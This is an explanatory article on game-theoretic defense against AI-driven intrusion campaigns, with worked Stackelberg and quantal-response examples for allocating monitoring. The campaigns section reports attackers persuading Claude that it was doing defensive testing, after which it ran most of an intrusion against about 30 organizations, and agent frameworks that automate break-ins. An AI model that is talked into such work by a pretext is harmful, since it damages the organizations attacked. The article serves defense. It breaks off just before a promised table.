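# Game theoretic models of defense against AI-driven intrusion campaigns

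## AI-driven intrusion campaigns and the idea of a security game

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender who cannot protect everything and an attacker who chooses where to strike. In the most common form, the Stackelberg security game, the defender first commits to a plan for placing guards, which the attacker may observe before choosing a target. The game is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analyzed markets in which one firm sets its output and the others respond. In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using such a model to place checkpoints. Researchers have also applied these models to computer networks, where the guards are security staff and software and the targets are servers, accounts and databases.

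An intrusion campaign is a series of attempts by one attacker to break into many networks or to move through one. These campaigns used to take many hours of skilled human work, which limited the number of targets. During 2025 and 2026, attackers began to hand much of this work to AI agents, which are language models that choose their own next steps and carry them out with tools.

### The stages of an intrusion

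Breaking into a network takes a chain of steps. The division below is standard, and the US Federal Bureau of Investigation used it in *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert about an attack tool that many groups now share.

An intruder starts with reconnaissance, mapping which of the victim's systems face the internet and testing them for weaknesses. The intruder then gains initial access through a software flaw, a weak password or a stolen login, often on a neglected system such as a supplier portal or an old employee application. To keep that access even if the victim fixes the original weakness, the intruder secures a foothold, for instance by installing a small program or adding a new login. The next step is privilege escalation, moving from an ordinary account to an administrator's. With those rights the intruder surveys the network from the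 inside. In one ARTEX case the agents listed more than 110,000 entries in the victim's directory of users and machines. The intruder then moves from machine to machine toward whatever is valuable, which is called lateral movement, and usually finishes by copying the data out.

The defender can stop the intrusion at any step in this chain, and most steps produce activity that can be detected. The FBI noted that ARTEX generates traffic conspicuous enough to set off alarms. In the cases behind the alert, security software on individual machines also blocked attempts to reach the domain controllers, the servers that control who may log in to what. The hard part is noticing and reacting before the last step.

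### The campaigns so far

Until recently, AI mostly assisted human attackers. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers in the last quarter of 2025 were using AI to do reconnaissance, trick victims and write malware faster. In March 2026, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) found that people still controlled goals, targets and deployment.

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it linked to the Chinese state, had used the company's Claude model to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss's summary, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, the group convinced Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests, and Claude then carried out 80 to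 90 percent of the operation by itself, by Anthropic's estimate. SOCRadar's *Rise of the AI-Driven Espionage Engine* reports that the attacks took place in September 2025 and that only a few of the break-ins succeeded.

ARTEX made similar capabilities available to many more people. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it as free, open-source software in July 2026 and described it as a tool for penetration testing, which means breaking into a network with its owner's permission to find weak points. The user types a goal in ordinary language, and a team of AI agents turns it into commands and runs them. ARTEX doesn't include a language model, so the user connects one, which can be a leading American model or a cheap Chinese one. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu et al., 2026) notes that by late August both criminals and spies were using ARTEX in real intrusions. Attacks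 on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people.

The developer withdrew ARTEX on October 8. By then other people had copied it, and the FBI found modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition still in circulation. In early November researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles open to the internet. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a later count of 8,427 consoles in web-crawl data from June to late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some consoles belong to researchers and licensed testers, so neither figure is a count of attackers, but the withdrawal probably did not stop the spread.

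The best-documented ARTEX campaign is the work of Storm-0940, Microsoft's name for a group aligned with the Chinese government and active since 2021. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), published on October 21, blames the group for an attack on ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other firms' computers. The attackers stole credentials belonging to ConnectWise's backup service and used them to try to enter its customers' systems. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) quotes the findings at length. Since September the group had broken into organizations in government, defense, finance, energy and other fields, and several times it gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a victim. Most of its attempts failed, and on October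 11 alone Microsoft logged more than 111,000 failed sign-ins.

The reach of the ConnectWise attack is less clear. According to the FBI's alert as first issued, the attack gave access to more than 2,250 customer environments. The text of the alert published on November 19 in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) instead describes attempted sign-ins at that many environments. The weaker wording is safer to rely on.

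Other groups quickly adopted the framework. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) traces attacks on financial firms from October onward to Storm-3358, a financially motivated group. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists six groups that, by November 25, were using the framework to speed up work they were already doing.

CyberStrikeAI, a rival to ARTEX, is also an open-source penetration-testing tool. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes what the security company TrendAI found on three servers that attackers had left exposed while working against targets in Japan. On one server, CyberStrikeAI had divided the work among 44 agents, which probed at least 19 identifiable organizations within a short period in October and filed a report on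 each in the same format. On the other two, people did the hacking, with AI helping to plan and build tools in one case and only writing scripts in the other. The sample is small, but AI did the hacking on only one of the three servers, so not every current attack should be treated as autonomous.

On December 1, Microsoft researchers Maniath and Jasmin (2026), in *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems*, reported on a CyberStrikeAI intrusion at an internet provider. According to the timeline in Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026), the intruder was querying subscriber records seven minutes after the first command that investigators recovered. After 13 minutes, it had planted remote-control programs on three more servers. Several of these jobs ran at once. The defenders contained the intrusion within a few hours. The timeline excludes any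 preparation before the first recovered command.

On December 5 the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to AI attack frameworks in general. Its notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), says the campaigns began by October at the latest and lists government and law enforcement among the targets. ("Super intelligence" is the term that a presidential order tells US agencies to use for AI.) *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the bureau named no victims or culprits, although CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" such attacks. ThreatRoundup adds that people still pick the targets and supervise the runs. In game terms, then, the attacker is a person with a goal, and the AI agent decides how to pursue it.

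### What changes when an agent does the work

The clearest change is in cost. From September 25, 2026, one hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites over a few weeks and got into about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the AI models cost the hacker about $5,000, or roughly $4 per website tried and $50 per company breached. That figure excludes the hacker's time setting up the operation and comes from a single case. Other attackers may pay less. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that Amazon's investigators found groups that used ARTEX to steal access keys for AI services, then used the stolen keys to run the next round of theft.

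Attacks have also become faster, though how much this matters depends on the step. During the ConnectWise attack, sign-in attempts came at 2,900 a minute. No analyst can read alerts at that rate, but nearly 98 percent of the responses were automatic account lockouts. It is harder to defend against a successful sign-in that goes unnoticed and that an agent follows up within minutes. For this reason, the FBI now advises organizations to let software cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, and to have staff review these actions afterwards.

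GTG-1002, which had state backing, targeted about 30 organizations. A year later, one person's agents targeted 1,200. The comparison is loose because the two attackers had different goals, but nothing in the later case suggests that 1,200 was the limit. The agents mostly use familiar methods against each target. TrendAI's researchers concluded that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", and that the novelty lies in trying thousands of them at once.

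Of these changes, the growing similarity among attackers has the weakest evidence, though some of it is solid. Six groups with different motives run the same framework, and the FBI reported that one line of cheap models, DeepSeek Flash, dominates on the attacker-controlled ARTEX installations that analysts have examined. Those installations probably over-represent careless operators, since careful ones are harder to find. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, found that agents used standard hacking tools yet left recognizable traces. Attackers who share a model might plausibly also pick the same targets and fall for the same tricks, and much of a defender's planning depends on whether they do, but the campaign reports alone do not establish it.

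### The defender's three means

A defender facing such campaigns should patch flaws and remove weak passwords. No organization fixes every weakness, however, and it has three kinds of protection to divide among those that remain.

Monitoring means watching systems and responding to alarms. Sensors may record everything on a network, but people or software must examine the records in time to act on them, and staff and computing power are limited.

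Decoys are fakes that a defender plants for intruders to touch. A decoy computer or service is called a honeypot, and a decoy piece of data, such as a fake password whose use raises an alarm, is called a honeytoken. Honest users have no reason to touch either, so a touch is strong evidence of an intruder. Decoys therefore reduce the need for monitoring, but they take resources to build and keep believable. In tests by Roh and colleagues, the AI agent ARTEX reported a planted fake secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks.

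Obfuscation means changing what an intruder sees, so that real systems are harder to find, identify or reach. A hospital does this when it keeps its drugs behind an unmarked door. Obfuscation also inconveniences legitimate users, such as the nurses who need to find that door.

### Two guards and three doors

Suppose a house has three doors and its owner employs two guards. One door leads to jewels worth $6,000, another to paintings worth $3,000, and the third to silver worth $2,000. Each night a burglar tries one door. If a guard is there, the burglar leaves with nothing. Otherwise, the burglar takes what is inside. This is a complete security game, with two players, a set of plans for each, and payoffs, meaning what each player gains or loses under each combination of plans.

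If the owner guards the jewels and the paintings every night, a burglar who has watched the house for a week takes the silver, and the owner loses $2,000 a night. If the owner instead picks one door at random to leave unguarded each night, with equal probability, the burglar always tries the jewels and succeeds one night in three. Randomizing in this way doesn't reduce the owner's average loss, which is still $2,000 a night.

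A better plan is to roll a die each night to choose which door goes unguarded. On a 1 it is the jewels, on a 2 or 3 the paintings, and on a 4, 5 or 6 the silver. The burglar can then expect $1,000 from any door, since that is one sixth of $6,000, one third of $3,000 and half of $2,000. The plan halves the expected loss with the same two guards. The owner can publish the rule as long as each night's roll stays secret. A door's coverage is the chance that a guard is there when the burglar arrives, which is five in six for the jewels, two in three for the paintings and one in two for the silver.

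A plan like this, which the defender fixes first and the attacker may observe, is called a commitment. Letting the burglar study the plan does no harm in the example so far, and it starts to help the owner once the two players value things differently. If insurance pays for half the silver, losing it costs the owner only $1,000. The owner can then shift a little coverage from the silver to the other doors. The burglar sees that the silver is now slightly the best target and tries for it every night, and the owner's average loss falls to just over $500.

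This works only if the owner sticks to the plan. If the guards chose their posts afresh each evening, they would soon notice that the burglar always goes for the silver, and would move there. The burglar would then go back to the jewels, and the guards would follow. If neither side can commit, then in the stable outcome the burglar spreads visits over all three doors, at an average cost to the owner of about $670, compared with $500 when the owner commits to a plan first and keeps to it.

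Real intruders sometimes check the defenses before choosing a target. According to the FBI's alert, one intruder, once inside, listed the Windows machines that lacked a particular security product. A defense plan is therefore fragile if it depends on attackers not knowing which machines are covered. But an intruder who finishes in three hours has no time for a week of surveillance. Such an intruder can see which machines have sensors but cannot easily learn how often anyone reads the alerts.

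A more important difference is that the burglar in the story must pick one door, while an attacker in 2026 who pays $4 per attempt can try every door on the street and come back the next day. Other attackers may use the same model and be open to the same bait. The owner could spend part of the guards' wages on a false door with an alarm behind it, or on taking the signs off the real doors. The defender's problem is how to divide a limited budget among monitoring, decoys and obfuscation, which systems to use them on, and whether the answer changes when attacks are cheap and attackers are alike.

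## Writing down the game and solving it for monitoring

To apply a security game to a real network, a defender has to specify which systems an attacker might target, what each side gains or loses when an attack succeeds or fails, how much monitoring is available, and what the attacker knows about the monitoring plan. Specifying these is most of the work, because finding the best plan is then a routine calculation that takes seconds for a few thousand systems.

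### Systems, payoffs and budget

A system here is anything an attacker can capture as a single target, from one server to a branch office's entire network. Listing more systems makes the plan more precise but requires more guesses about their value, so it makes sense to group machines that hold similar things and have similar weaknesses.

*Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) sets out the standard form of the game, in which each system has four payoffs: one each for the attacker and the defender if the system is watched, and one each if it is not. Each side's payoff depends only on which system the attacker chooses and whether the defender is watching it. This keeps the calculation small, but it is a strong assumption for networks, where compromising one machine often helps the attacker compromise the next.

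A firm can estimate its own losses from repair bills, fines and lost business. The attacker's payoffs are harder to estimate. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) builds them from public severity scores for software flaws. It combines the scores of the flaw on each machine with the probability that an attempt to exploit it works, then rescales the result to run from 1 to 10. These inputs have the advantage that anyone can check them, but a severity score describes only the flaw, and two machines with the same flaw may hold data of very different value.

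The model must also specify how much an attacker loses when caught. A human intruder may lose weeks of work, while an attacker whose AI agent gets blocked may lose only the roughly $4 spent on the attempt.

One unit of the monitoring budget is enough staff time and computing power to watch one system all the time. With *m* units, the coverages of all systems can add up to at most *m*, and none can exceed 1. Kiekintveld and colleagues proved that if every unit can go to any system, the defender can achieve any coverages within these limits with a random schedule.

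When one unit watches several systems together, the defender cannot always choose how often to watch each system separately. Suppose a sensor can sit either on a link that carries traffic for systems 1 and 2 or on one that carries traffic for systems 2 and 3. If it covers systems 1 and 3 half the time each, it also covers system 2 all the time. The calculation can account for such limits if the defender lists the combinations of systems that can be covered together.

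The simple game also leaves out ordinary users. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2025) counts them as a third kind of player, whose mistakes let attackers in. Users also set off most of the false alarms that take up analysts' time, as the alarm games below show.

### What the attacker knows

Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, solved their game on the same networks under three assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. The intruder is already inside and moves toward a critical asset along an attack graph. The points on this graph are weaknesses or captured machines, and the arrows are the steps an intruder can take between them. The defender doesn't know where the intruder is and places a fixed number of detectors on the graph. A detector always catches an intruder who reaches its point.

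The defender returns at random moments, and the intruder moves between visits. If the intruder makes two moves on average between visits, the chance of completing *n* steps before the next visit is (2/3)ⁿ. That is 44 percent for a two-step route and 13 percent for a five-step one, so short routes matter most. The defender tries to minimize the intruder's chance of reaching the asset.

An intruder who sees the placement takes the best route around the detectors, so the defender picks the placement that makes this route least likely to succeed. An intruder who knows nothing treats every placement as equally likely, so the defender can work out the intruder's route in advance and put detectors on it. Between these extremes, an intruder has an estimate of how likely each point is to have a detector. The defender knows only the range this estimate comes from, so Kouam and Rass draw many possible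 estimates, work out the intruder's route for each, and choose the placement that gives the intruder the lowest average chance of success.

The paper's abstract describes these beliefs as accurate, but in the model the defender shapes them through deliberate leaks. The results for this case therefore apply more to a defender who misleads the intruder than to one who faces good reconnaissance.

How much the best plan changes with the assumptions depends on the shape of the network. The attack graph of a warehouse robot has 16 points, one of which lies on many of the routes, and all three assumptions led to the same placement of detectors. Five detectors cut the intruder's chance of success to 2.5 percent, compared with 16.7 percent when the defender guarded only the shortest path. The graph of Unguard, a web application deliberately left vulnerable for testing, has 33 points and four largely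 separate lines of attack, and the three plans differed. The best ones favored shared points, such as a database server on two lines of attack, and five detectors cut the intruder's chance to about 9 percent. Guarding the shortest path left it at 27.5 percent because the intruder took a parallel route.

A defender who is unsure how much the intruder knows has a good reason to plan for one who sees everything. Under that plan, the intruder's chance of success cannot exceed the figure the defender calculated, whatever the intruder knows or believes. Plans for less informed intruders do better on average if the defender has guessed the intruder's beliefs correctly, but they can do much worse if not, because they put detectors on the route the defender expected the intruder to take.

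However, Kouam and Rass consider only fixed placements, on the grounds that random ones are hard to carry out in a company. This overstates the danger from an observant intruder. In their six-point illustration, two short routes each give the intruder an 80 percent chance and a long one gives 35 percent, and the defender has one detector. Wherever the detector goes, an intruder who sees it takes an unwatched short route and succeeds 80 percent of the time. If the defender instead flips a coin to decide which short route to watch, and the intruder knows about the coin but can't see the result, the chance drops to 40 percent.

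In a Stackelberg security game, the attacker knows the probabilities the defender uses to allocate monitoring but not the resulting allocation. This assumption fits analysts' attention better than sensor placement, because intruders can often see where sensors are but not whose alerts an analyst will read tonight. Randomizing analysts' attention is therefore more useful than randomizing sensor positions.

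### The equilibrium

Number the systems from 1 to *n*. Let *G*ᵢ be what the attacker gains by taking system *i*, *P*ᵢ what a caught attacker loses there, and *L*ᵢ what the defender loses if the attack succeeds. To keep the formulas short, suppose the defender loses nothing on catching the attacker. A plan *c* gives each system a coverage *c*ᵢ. If the attacker goes for system *i*, the two sides can expect:

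Attacker's payoff: A(i, c) = (1 − cᵢ)Gᵢ − cᵢPᵢ

Defender's loss: D(i, c) = (1 − cᵢ)Lᵢ

A reply rule *r* names, for every plan *c* that the defender might adopt, the system *r*(*c*) that the attacker would go for. A plan *c*\* and a reply rule *r* form a strong Stackelberg equilibrium if they meet three conditions:

1. For every plan c, the attacker picks a best target: A(r(c), c) ≥ A(i, c) for every system i.
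2. If several systems tie for best, r(c) is the one among them with the smallest D(i, c).
3. No other plan within the budget serves the defender better: D(r(c\*), c\*) ≤ D(r(c), c) for every plan c.

The reply rule covers even the plans that the defender never adopts, because the defender has to compare what would happen under each plan. The tie condition is included because without it there may be no best plan, only a series of plans that get closer and closer to an ideal without reaching it. Real attackers may not break ties in the defender's favor, which matters a good deal once attackers make mistakes.

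### One linear program per system

Suppose a small firm has a database, a mail server and a test machine, worth 10, 6 and 4 to an attacker. The firm loses the same amounts if they are compromised. If the attacker is caught, the attacker loses 2 and the firm loses nothing. The firm has one unit of monitoring to split among the three machines. If their coverages are c₁, c₂ and c₃, the attacker can expect 10 − 12c₁ from the database, 6 − 8c₂ from the mail server and 4 − 6c₃ from the test machine.

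The obvious plans do badly. If the firm always watches the database, the attacker takes the mail server and the firm loses 6. If it splits its attention equally, the attacker does best by targeting the database, and the expected loss is 6.67. If it divides its attention in proportion to value, the coverages are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The attacker still prefers the database, and the expected loss is 5.

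Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 how to find the best plan exactly. To find it, they guess which system the attacker will choose, find the best plan under which the attacker would choose it, repeat this for every system, and keep the best of these plans. Each guess leads to a linear program, a problem of maximizing or minimizing a weighted sum of the unknowns while keeping other weighted sums of them within fixed limits. Computers solve linear programs quickly.

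If the guess is the test machine, the program is:

Minimize 4(1 − c₃)

subject to 4 − 6c₃ ≥ 10 − 12c₁

4 − 6c₃ ≥ 6 − 8c₂

c₁ + c₂ + c₃ ≤ 1, with each coverage between 0 and 1.

The firm wants to watch the test machine as much as possible while keeping it the attacker's best option. Watching it more makes it less attractive, so the firm must also watch the other two systems enough that the attacker doesn't prefer them. The budget runs out when all three are equally attractive, at coverages of 5/9, 1/3 and 1/9.

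The programs for the database and the mail server run into the same limits and give the same coverages. They differ only in what the firm loses:

| System | Value | Coverage | Attacker's expected payoff | Firm's expected loss if attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 10 | 5/9 | 10/3 | 4.44 |
| Mail server | 6 | 1/3 | 10/3 | 4.00 |
| Test machine | 4 | 1/9 | 10/3 | 3.56 |

The test machine's program gives the smallest loss, so in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium the attacker targets the test machine and the firm expects to lose 3.56. Even if the attacker chose the database instead, the firm's loss of 4.44 would be smaller than under any of the obvious plans.

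The firm could carry out the plan by drawing one of nine cards from a hat at the start of each shift, with five cards marked for the database, three for the mail server and one for the test machine. In most games the separate programs give different plans, and the defender keeps the best. Conitzer and Korzhyk showed in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* that the separate programs can be merged into a single linear program.

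### Leveling the attacker's payoff

The method above handles any game between one defender and one type of attacker, but it gets slow when the defender has many units to place, because the general form lists every possible assignment as a separate option. With 100 systems and 10 units, there are about 17 trillion assignments. Kiekintveld and colleagues avoid the list by working with coverages alone, which leaves one unknown per system.

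Their fastest method, called ORIGAMI, relies on a pattern visible in the table. The best plan makes the attacker indifferent among all the systems worth attacking. If the attacker's payoff has been brought down to some level *k*, each of those systems needs a coverage of

cᵢ = (Gᵢ − k) / (Gᵢ + Pᵢ)

and the defender only has to find the lowest *k* that the budget allows. Starting with the most attractive system, ORIGAMI adds coverage until that system is no better than the next, then adds coverage to both until they are no better than the one after, and so on.

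In the firm's case, the attacker's payoff from the database starts at 10. Lowering it to 6, the same as the mail server's, takes a coverage of 4/12, or one third of the unit. Lowering both payoffs to 4, the same as the test machine's, takes coverages of 1/2 on the database and 1/4 on the mail server, which uses three quarters of the unit. The last quarter is split among all three systems so that their payoffs stay equal. Lowering the payoff by 1 takes 1/12 more coverage on the database, 1/8 on the mail server and 1/6 on the test machine, or 3/8 in total. The last quarter therefore lowers it by 2/3, from 4 to 10/3, and the final coverages are 5/9, 1/3 and 1/9, as before.

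At the same rate, a second unit of monitoring would lower the attacker's payoff by another 8/3, to 2/3, and halve the firm's loss on every system.

This method requires that watching any system helps the defender and hurts the attacker, which is a mild condition. On a 2009 computer with two gigabytes of memory, Kiekintveld and colleagues solved games with 3,000 systems in seconds and one with a million systems and 10,000 units in an hour and a half. The best earlier method ran out of memory at around 20 systems. If a company can estimate its payoffs, computing time won't prevent it from solving the basic game.

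Solving the game can become difficult when the defender has to choose combinations of places on an attack graph and the network keeps changing. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (Sayed, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies honeypots on networks that lose machines without warning. Each loss requires solving a new linear program, whose size grows exponentially with the number of honeypots.

Sayed and colleagues tested whether a language model could produce a defense plan directly, without doing the calculation. They scored each plan by the extra loss that a perfect attacker could inflict on a defender who followed it, so lower is better. Over 1,524 test cases, placing the honeypots uniformly at random scored 480. Six freely downloadable models scored between 588 and 867, and four commercial ones between 511 and 541, so all ten did worse than random placement. Training on solved examples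 improved all six downloadable models, and the best reached 217, while the linear program scored 9. A rule of thumb that put honeypots on the most connected parts of the network scored 636, worse than random placement, because a perfect attacker can predict where the honeypots are and avoid them.

The commercial models in this test were small and cheap, and they had to answer without running a solver. A defender using an AI agent for this should have it write and run the linear program.

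### When to commit openly

If the attacker cannot observe the firm's plan, the two sides in effect move at the same time, and the usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. In the example, the firm's coverages are still 5/9, 1/3 and 1/9, but the attacker no longer always chooses the test machine. It attacks the database about 19 percent of the time, the mail server 32 percent and the test machine 48 percent, and the firm's average loss is 3.87.

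Announcing the plan lowers this to 3.56, or slightly more if the firm trims the test machine's coverage a little so that the attacker clearly prefers it. Like the owner of the insured silver, the firm gains by steering the attacker toward the system it least minds losing, and must keep each draw secret.

Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, explain why a defender never does worse in equilibrium by openly committing to a strategy first. The defender could always announce the Nash strategy, and if the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor, the attacker's reply would be at least as good for the defender as in the Nash equilibrium. Another strategy may do better. In a zero-sum game, the defender gains nothing by influencing the attacker's choice, so openness and secrecy give the defender the same payoff.

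Their main result is more useful in practice. Suppose that whenever a unit can watch some set of systems, it can also watch any subset of them. Then every plan that is best when the attacker is watching is also a Nash plan. The defender doesn't need to know whether the attacker has seen the plan, because the same one is right in both cases. Few firms will want to publish their monitoring odds for the gain in the example, which is only about 8 percent. For them, the result mostly means that they lose nothing if the odds leak.

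Another reason to prefer the Stackelberg version is that an attacker who can see the odds needs to know only those odds to reply. In a Nash equilibrium, the attacker also has to know the defender's payoffs, and an outsider is unlikely to know how much a firm would mind losing its test machine.

These results depend on the attacker going for one system at a time. Korzhyk and colleagues found that when an attacker can hit several at once, the best open plan is often no longer a Nash plan, so the defender has to know what the attacker has seen. The best plan can also change. If an attacker tries all three of the firm's systems and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the leveled plan loses 4.44 + 4.00 + 3.56 = 12, while watching only the database, which was a poor plan against a single attack, loses 10.

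That is a serious limitation for AI-driven campaigns, in which attackers can try every target with little effort. The single-target game fits best when the attacker must concentrate on one target, such as when an intruder inside the network has time to follow up only one lead before the defenders react. When agents try every system in parallel, the defender should add up the losses across all of them before choosing a plan.

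### Ranking alarms

Many organizations have too few people to read their security alerts. Schlenker, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings*, worked with experts from the US Air Force, whose networks produce millions of alerts a day. Automatic screening removes most of them, but leaves thousands for a small team to review. Analysts usually start with the most serious alerts on the most important systems. An attacker who learns this can avoid review by staying on less important systems.

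Their game treats alarms much as the basic game treats systems. The defender sorts alarms into categories by system and severity. The attacker chooses a system and a method, and each method has its own odds of setting off a high-, medium- or low-severity alarm. Coverage is the share of a category's alarms that analysts check, adjusted for how good each analyst is at spotting that kind of attack. The defender looks for the plan that minimizes its loss against an attacker who knows the plan.

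Suppose the firm's one analyst can check 10 alarms per shift. The database produces 10 alarms, the mail server 30 and the test machine 20, and an attack adds one alarm that looks like the others from the same target. A caught attacker now neither gains nor loses anything. If the analyst checks all the database alarms, the attacker takes the mail server and the firm loses 6. The best plan is to check 5 of the database's alarms and 5 of the mail server's, chosen at random. The attacker then expects to gain 5 from attacking either one and only 4 from attacking the test machine, whose alarms the analyst never checks.

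The mail server gets as much of the analyst's time as the database, even though it is worth less, because it is noisier. An attacker can also gain by making noise. If the number of database alarms rose from 10 to 40, the firm's best plan would be to spend all 10 checks on the database, for an expected loss of 7.5. Schlenker and colleagues assume that both sides know the usual number of alarms from past averages. A flood of failed sign-ins like Storm-0940's breaks that assumption, so a defender should not rely on those averages during an attack. Merging repeated alarms before an analyst sees them saves time and helps protect the plan from such floods.

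The alarm game is harder to solve than the basic game because alarms take different amounts of time. The linear program might assign an analyst an average of 2.5 alarms per shift that each take 40 percent of the shift, but no schedule can achieve that average because an analyst can finish at most two. Schlenker and colleagues proved that finding the best workable plan is NP-hard even with a single analyst, meaning that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. The problem becomes easy again if each analyst takes the same time over every kind of alarm. A manager could approximate this by sorting alarms into batches that take about equally long.

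Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2017) reached much the same conclusions with a separate model in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization*. They found that simple rules for ranking alerts are very vulnerable to an attacker who knows them, and that the best ranking is hard to compute.

### When the payoffs are wrong

The coverage formula, cᵢ = (Gᵢ − k) / (Gᵢ + Pᵢ), contains only the attacker's payoffs. The defender's losses determine which of the tied systems the defender would rather see attacked, but not how much to watch each one. Only errors about the attacker's payoffs therefore distort the plan, and those are the numbers the defender knows least about.

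Suppose the firm's test machine holds a forgotten administrator password for the database, which makes the machine worth 10 to both sides instead of 4. The firm, unaware of this, still covers the machine only one ninth of the time. The attacker now expects 8.67 from the test machine and 3.33 from each of the others, so it always attacks the test machine. The firm's expected loss is 8.89 instead of the 3.56 it had calculated. Had it known about the password, it would have covered the database and the test machine 3/7 of the time each and the mail server 1/7, for an expected loss of 5.14.

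The opposite mistake does less harm. If the firm plans for a password that doesn't exist, it loses 5.14 when it could have lost 3.56. Of the two plans, the cautious one is better whenever the firm thinks the chance of such a password is above about 30 percent. Many networks contain forgotten credentials, so defenders should probably value minor machines more highly than their contents alone would justify. An attack graph helps with this by showing which minor machines lead to major ones.

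AI agents have probably changed the penalty for getting caught, too. The firm assumed that a caught attacker loses 2. If a caught attacker loses nothing, the same coverages give the attacker 4.44 from the database, 4.00 from the mail server and 3.56 from the test machine. The attacker now chooses the database, and the firm loses 4.44. The firm's best plan against this attacker is to cover the database 19/31 of the time, the mail server 11/31 and the test machine 1/31, which reduces its loss to 3.87. So a low penalty moves monitoring toward the most valuable systems.

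It also greatly increases the monitoring needed for deterrence. With a penalty of 2, the firm could bring the attacker's expected payoff down to zero on every system with coverages of 5/6, 3/4 and 2/3, a total of 2.25 units of monitoring. With no penalty, the attacker loses nothing when caught, so the firm would have to watch all three systems all the time. When an attempt costs $4, it is safer to assume that monitoring limits the damage than that it deters attackers.

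A defender can also put the uncertainty into the game itself by including several types of attacker, such as spies and extortionists, each with its own payoffs and probability. This is more realistic, but instead of one linear program per system, the defender must solve one for every combination of the types' replies, which makes 243 programs for three systems and five types. Korzhyk and colleagues noted that the exact methods available when they wrote were practical only for small games of this kind. For a larger network, a faster check is to solve the basic game again with each doubtful number raised and lowered in turn. The defender can then work on the few estimates that change the plan.

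## Allowing for attackers who do not reply perfectly

The plans so far assume that the attacker works out the expected payoff of every system and always chooses the best one. This assumption suits a cautious defender placing analysts, but it fits badly with decoys. A decoy works when an intruder mistakes it for something real, so a model in which attackers make no mistakes leaves out the benefit of using decoys. AI agents do make such mistakes, as ARTEX did with the planted secrets in the tests by Roh and colleagues.

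A perfect reply also requires the attacker to know the coverages exactly and to value each system as the defender expects. An attacker who slightly misjudges the coverages, or values the systems a little differently, will look to the defender like one who makes small errors.

### The quantal response formula

Quantal response is a model in which a player chooses better options more often, but not always. The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey built it into game theory in 1995, and the US Coast Guard's PROTECT patrol system was its first use in the field. If *A*(*i*, *c*) is the attacker's expected payoff from system *i* under plan *c*, as before, the probability of an attack on system *i* is

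qᵢ = exp(λA(i, c)) / Σⱼ exp(λA(j, c))

where exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The sum runs over all the systems and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The rationality parameter λ sets how reliably the attacker picks the best option. If one system is worth *d* more to the attacker than another, the attacker is exp(λ*d*) times as likely to choose it. At λ = 0 the attacker picks at random. At λ = 0.5 an advantage of 2 makes a system 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. As λ grows, the attacker comes closer to always choosing the best system, as the strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes.

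If the firm covers its database, mail server and test machine a third of the time each, the attacker's expected payoff is 6 from the database, 3.33 from the mail server and 2 from the test machine.

| λ | Attacks on database | On mail server | On test machine | Firm's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 4.44 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 19% | 10% | 5.78 |
| 2 | 99% | under 1% | under 1% | 6.65 |
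| Infinite | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6.67 |

This plan leaves the database badly exposed, so the firm does better when the attacker sometimes misses the opportunity.

### What ties cost

The firm's equilibrium plan limits its loss to 3.56 only if the attacker breaks a three-way tie in the firm's favor. A quantal attacker splits an exact tie evenly, whatever the value of λ, so the firm's expected loss is 4.00, the average of 4.44, 4.00 and 3.56. If the attacker breaks the tie against the firm, the firm loses 4.44.

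Slightly reducing the test machine's coverage would draw a perfect attacker to it, because that attacker responds to any difference in value, but a quantal attacker responds reliably only to differences that are large compared with 1/λ. At λ = 0.5, even if the firm stops watching the test machine and makes the other two equally attractive, the test machine is worth only 1.2 more to the attacker than either of the others, and the attacker still goes elsewhere about half the time.

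A better approach is to choose the coverages that minimize the firm's loss when the attacker replies according to the formula. This plan is called a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium. It needs no rule for ties, because the formula already gives the attacker's reply to every plan. For the firm, the best plans come out as follows:

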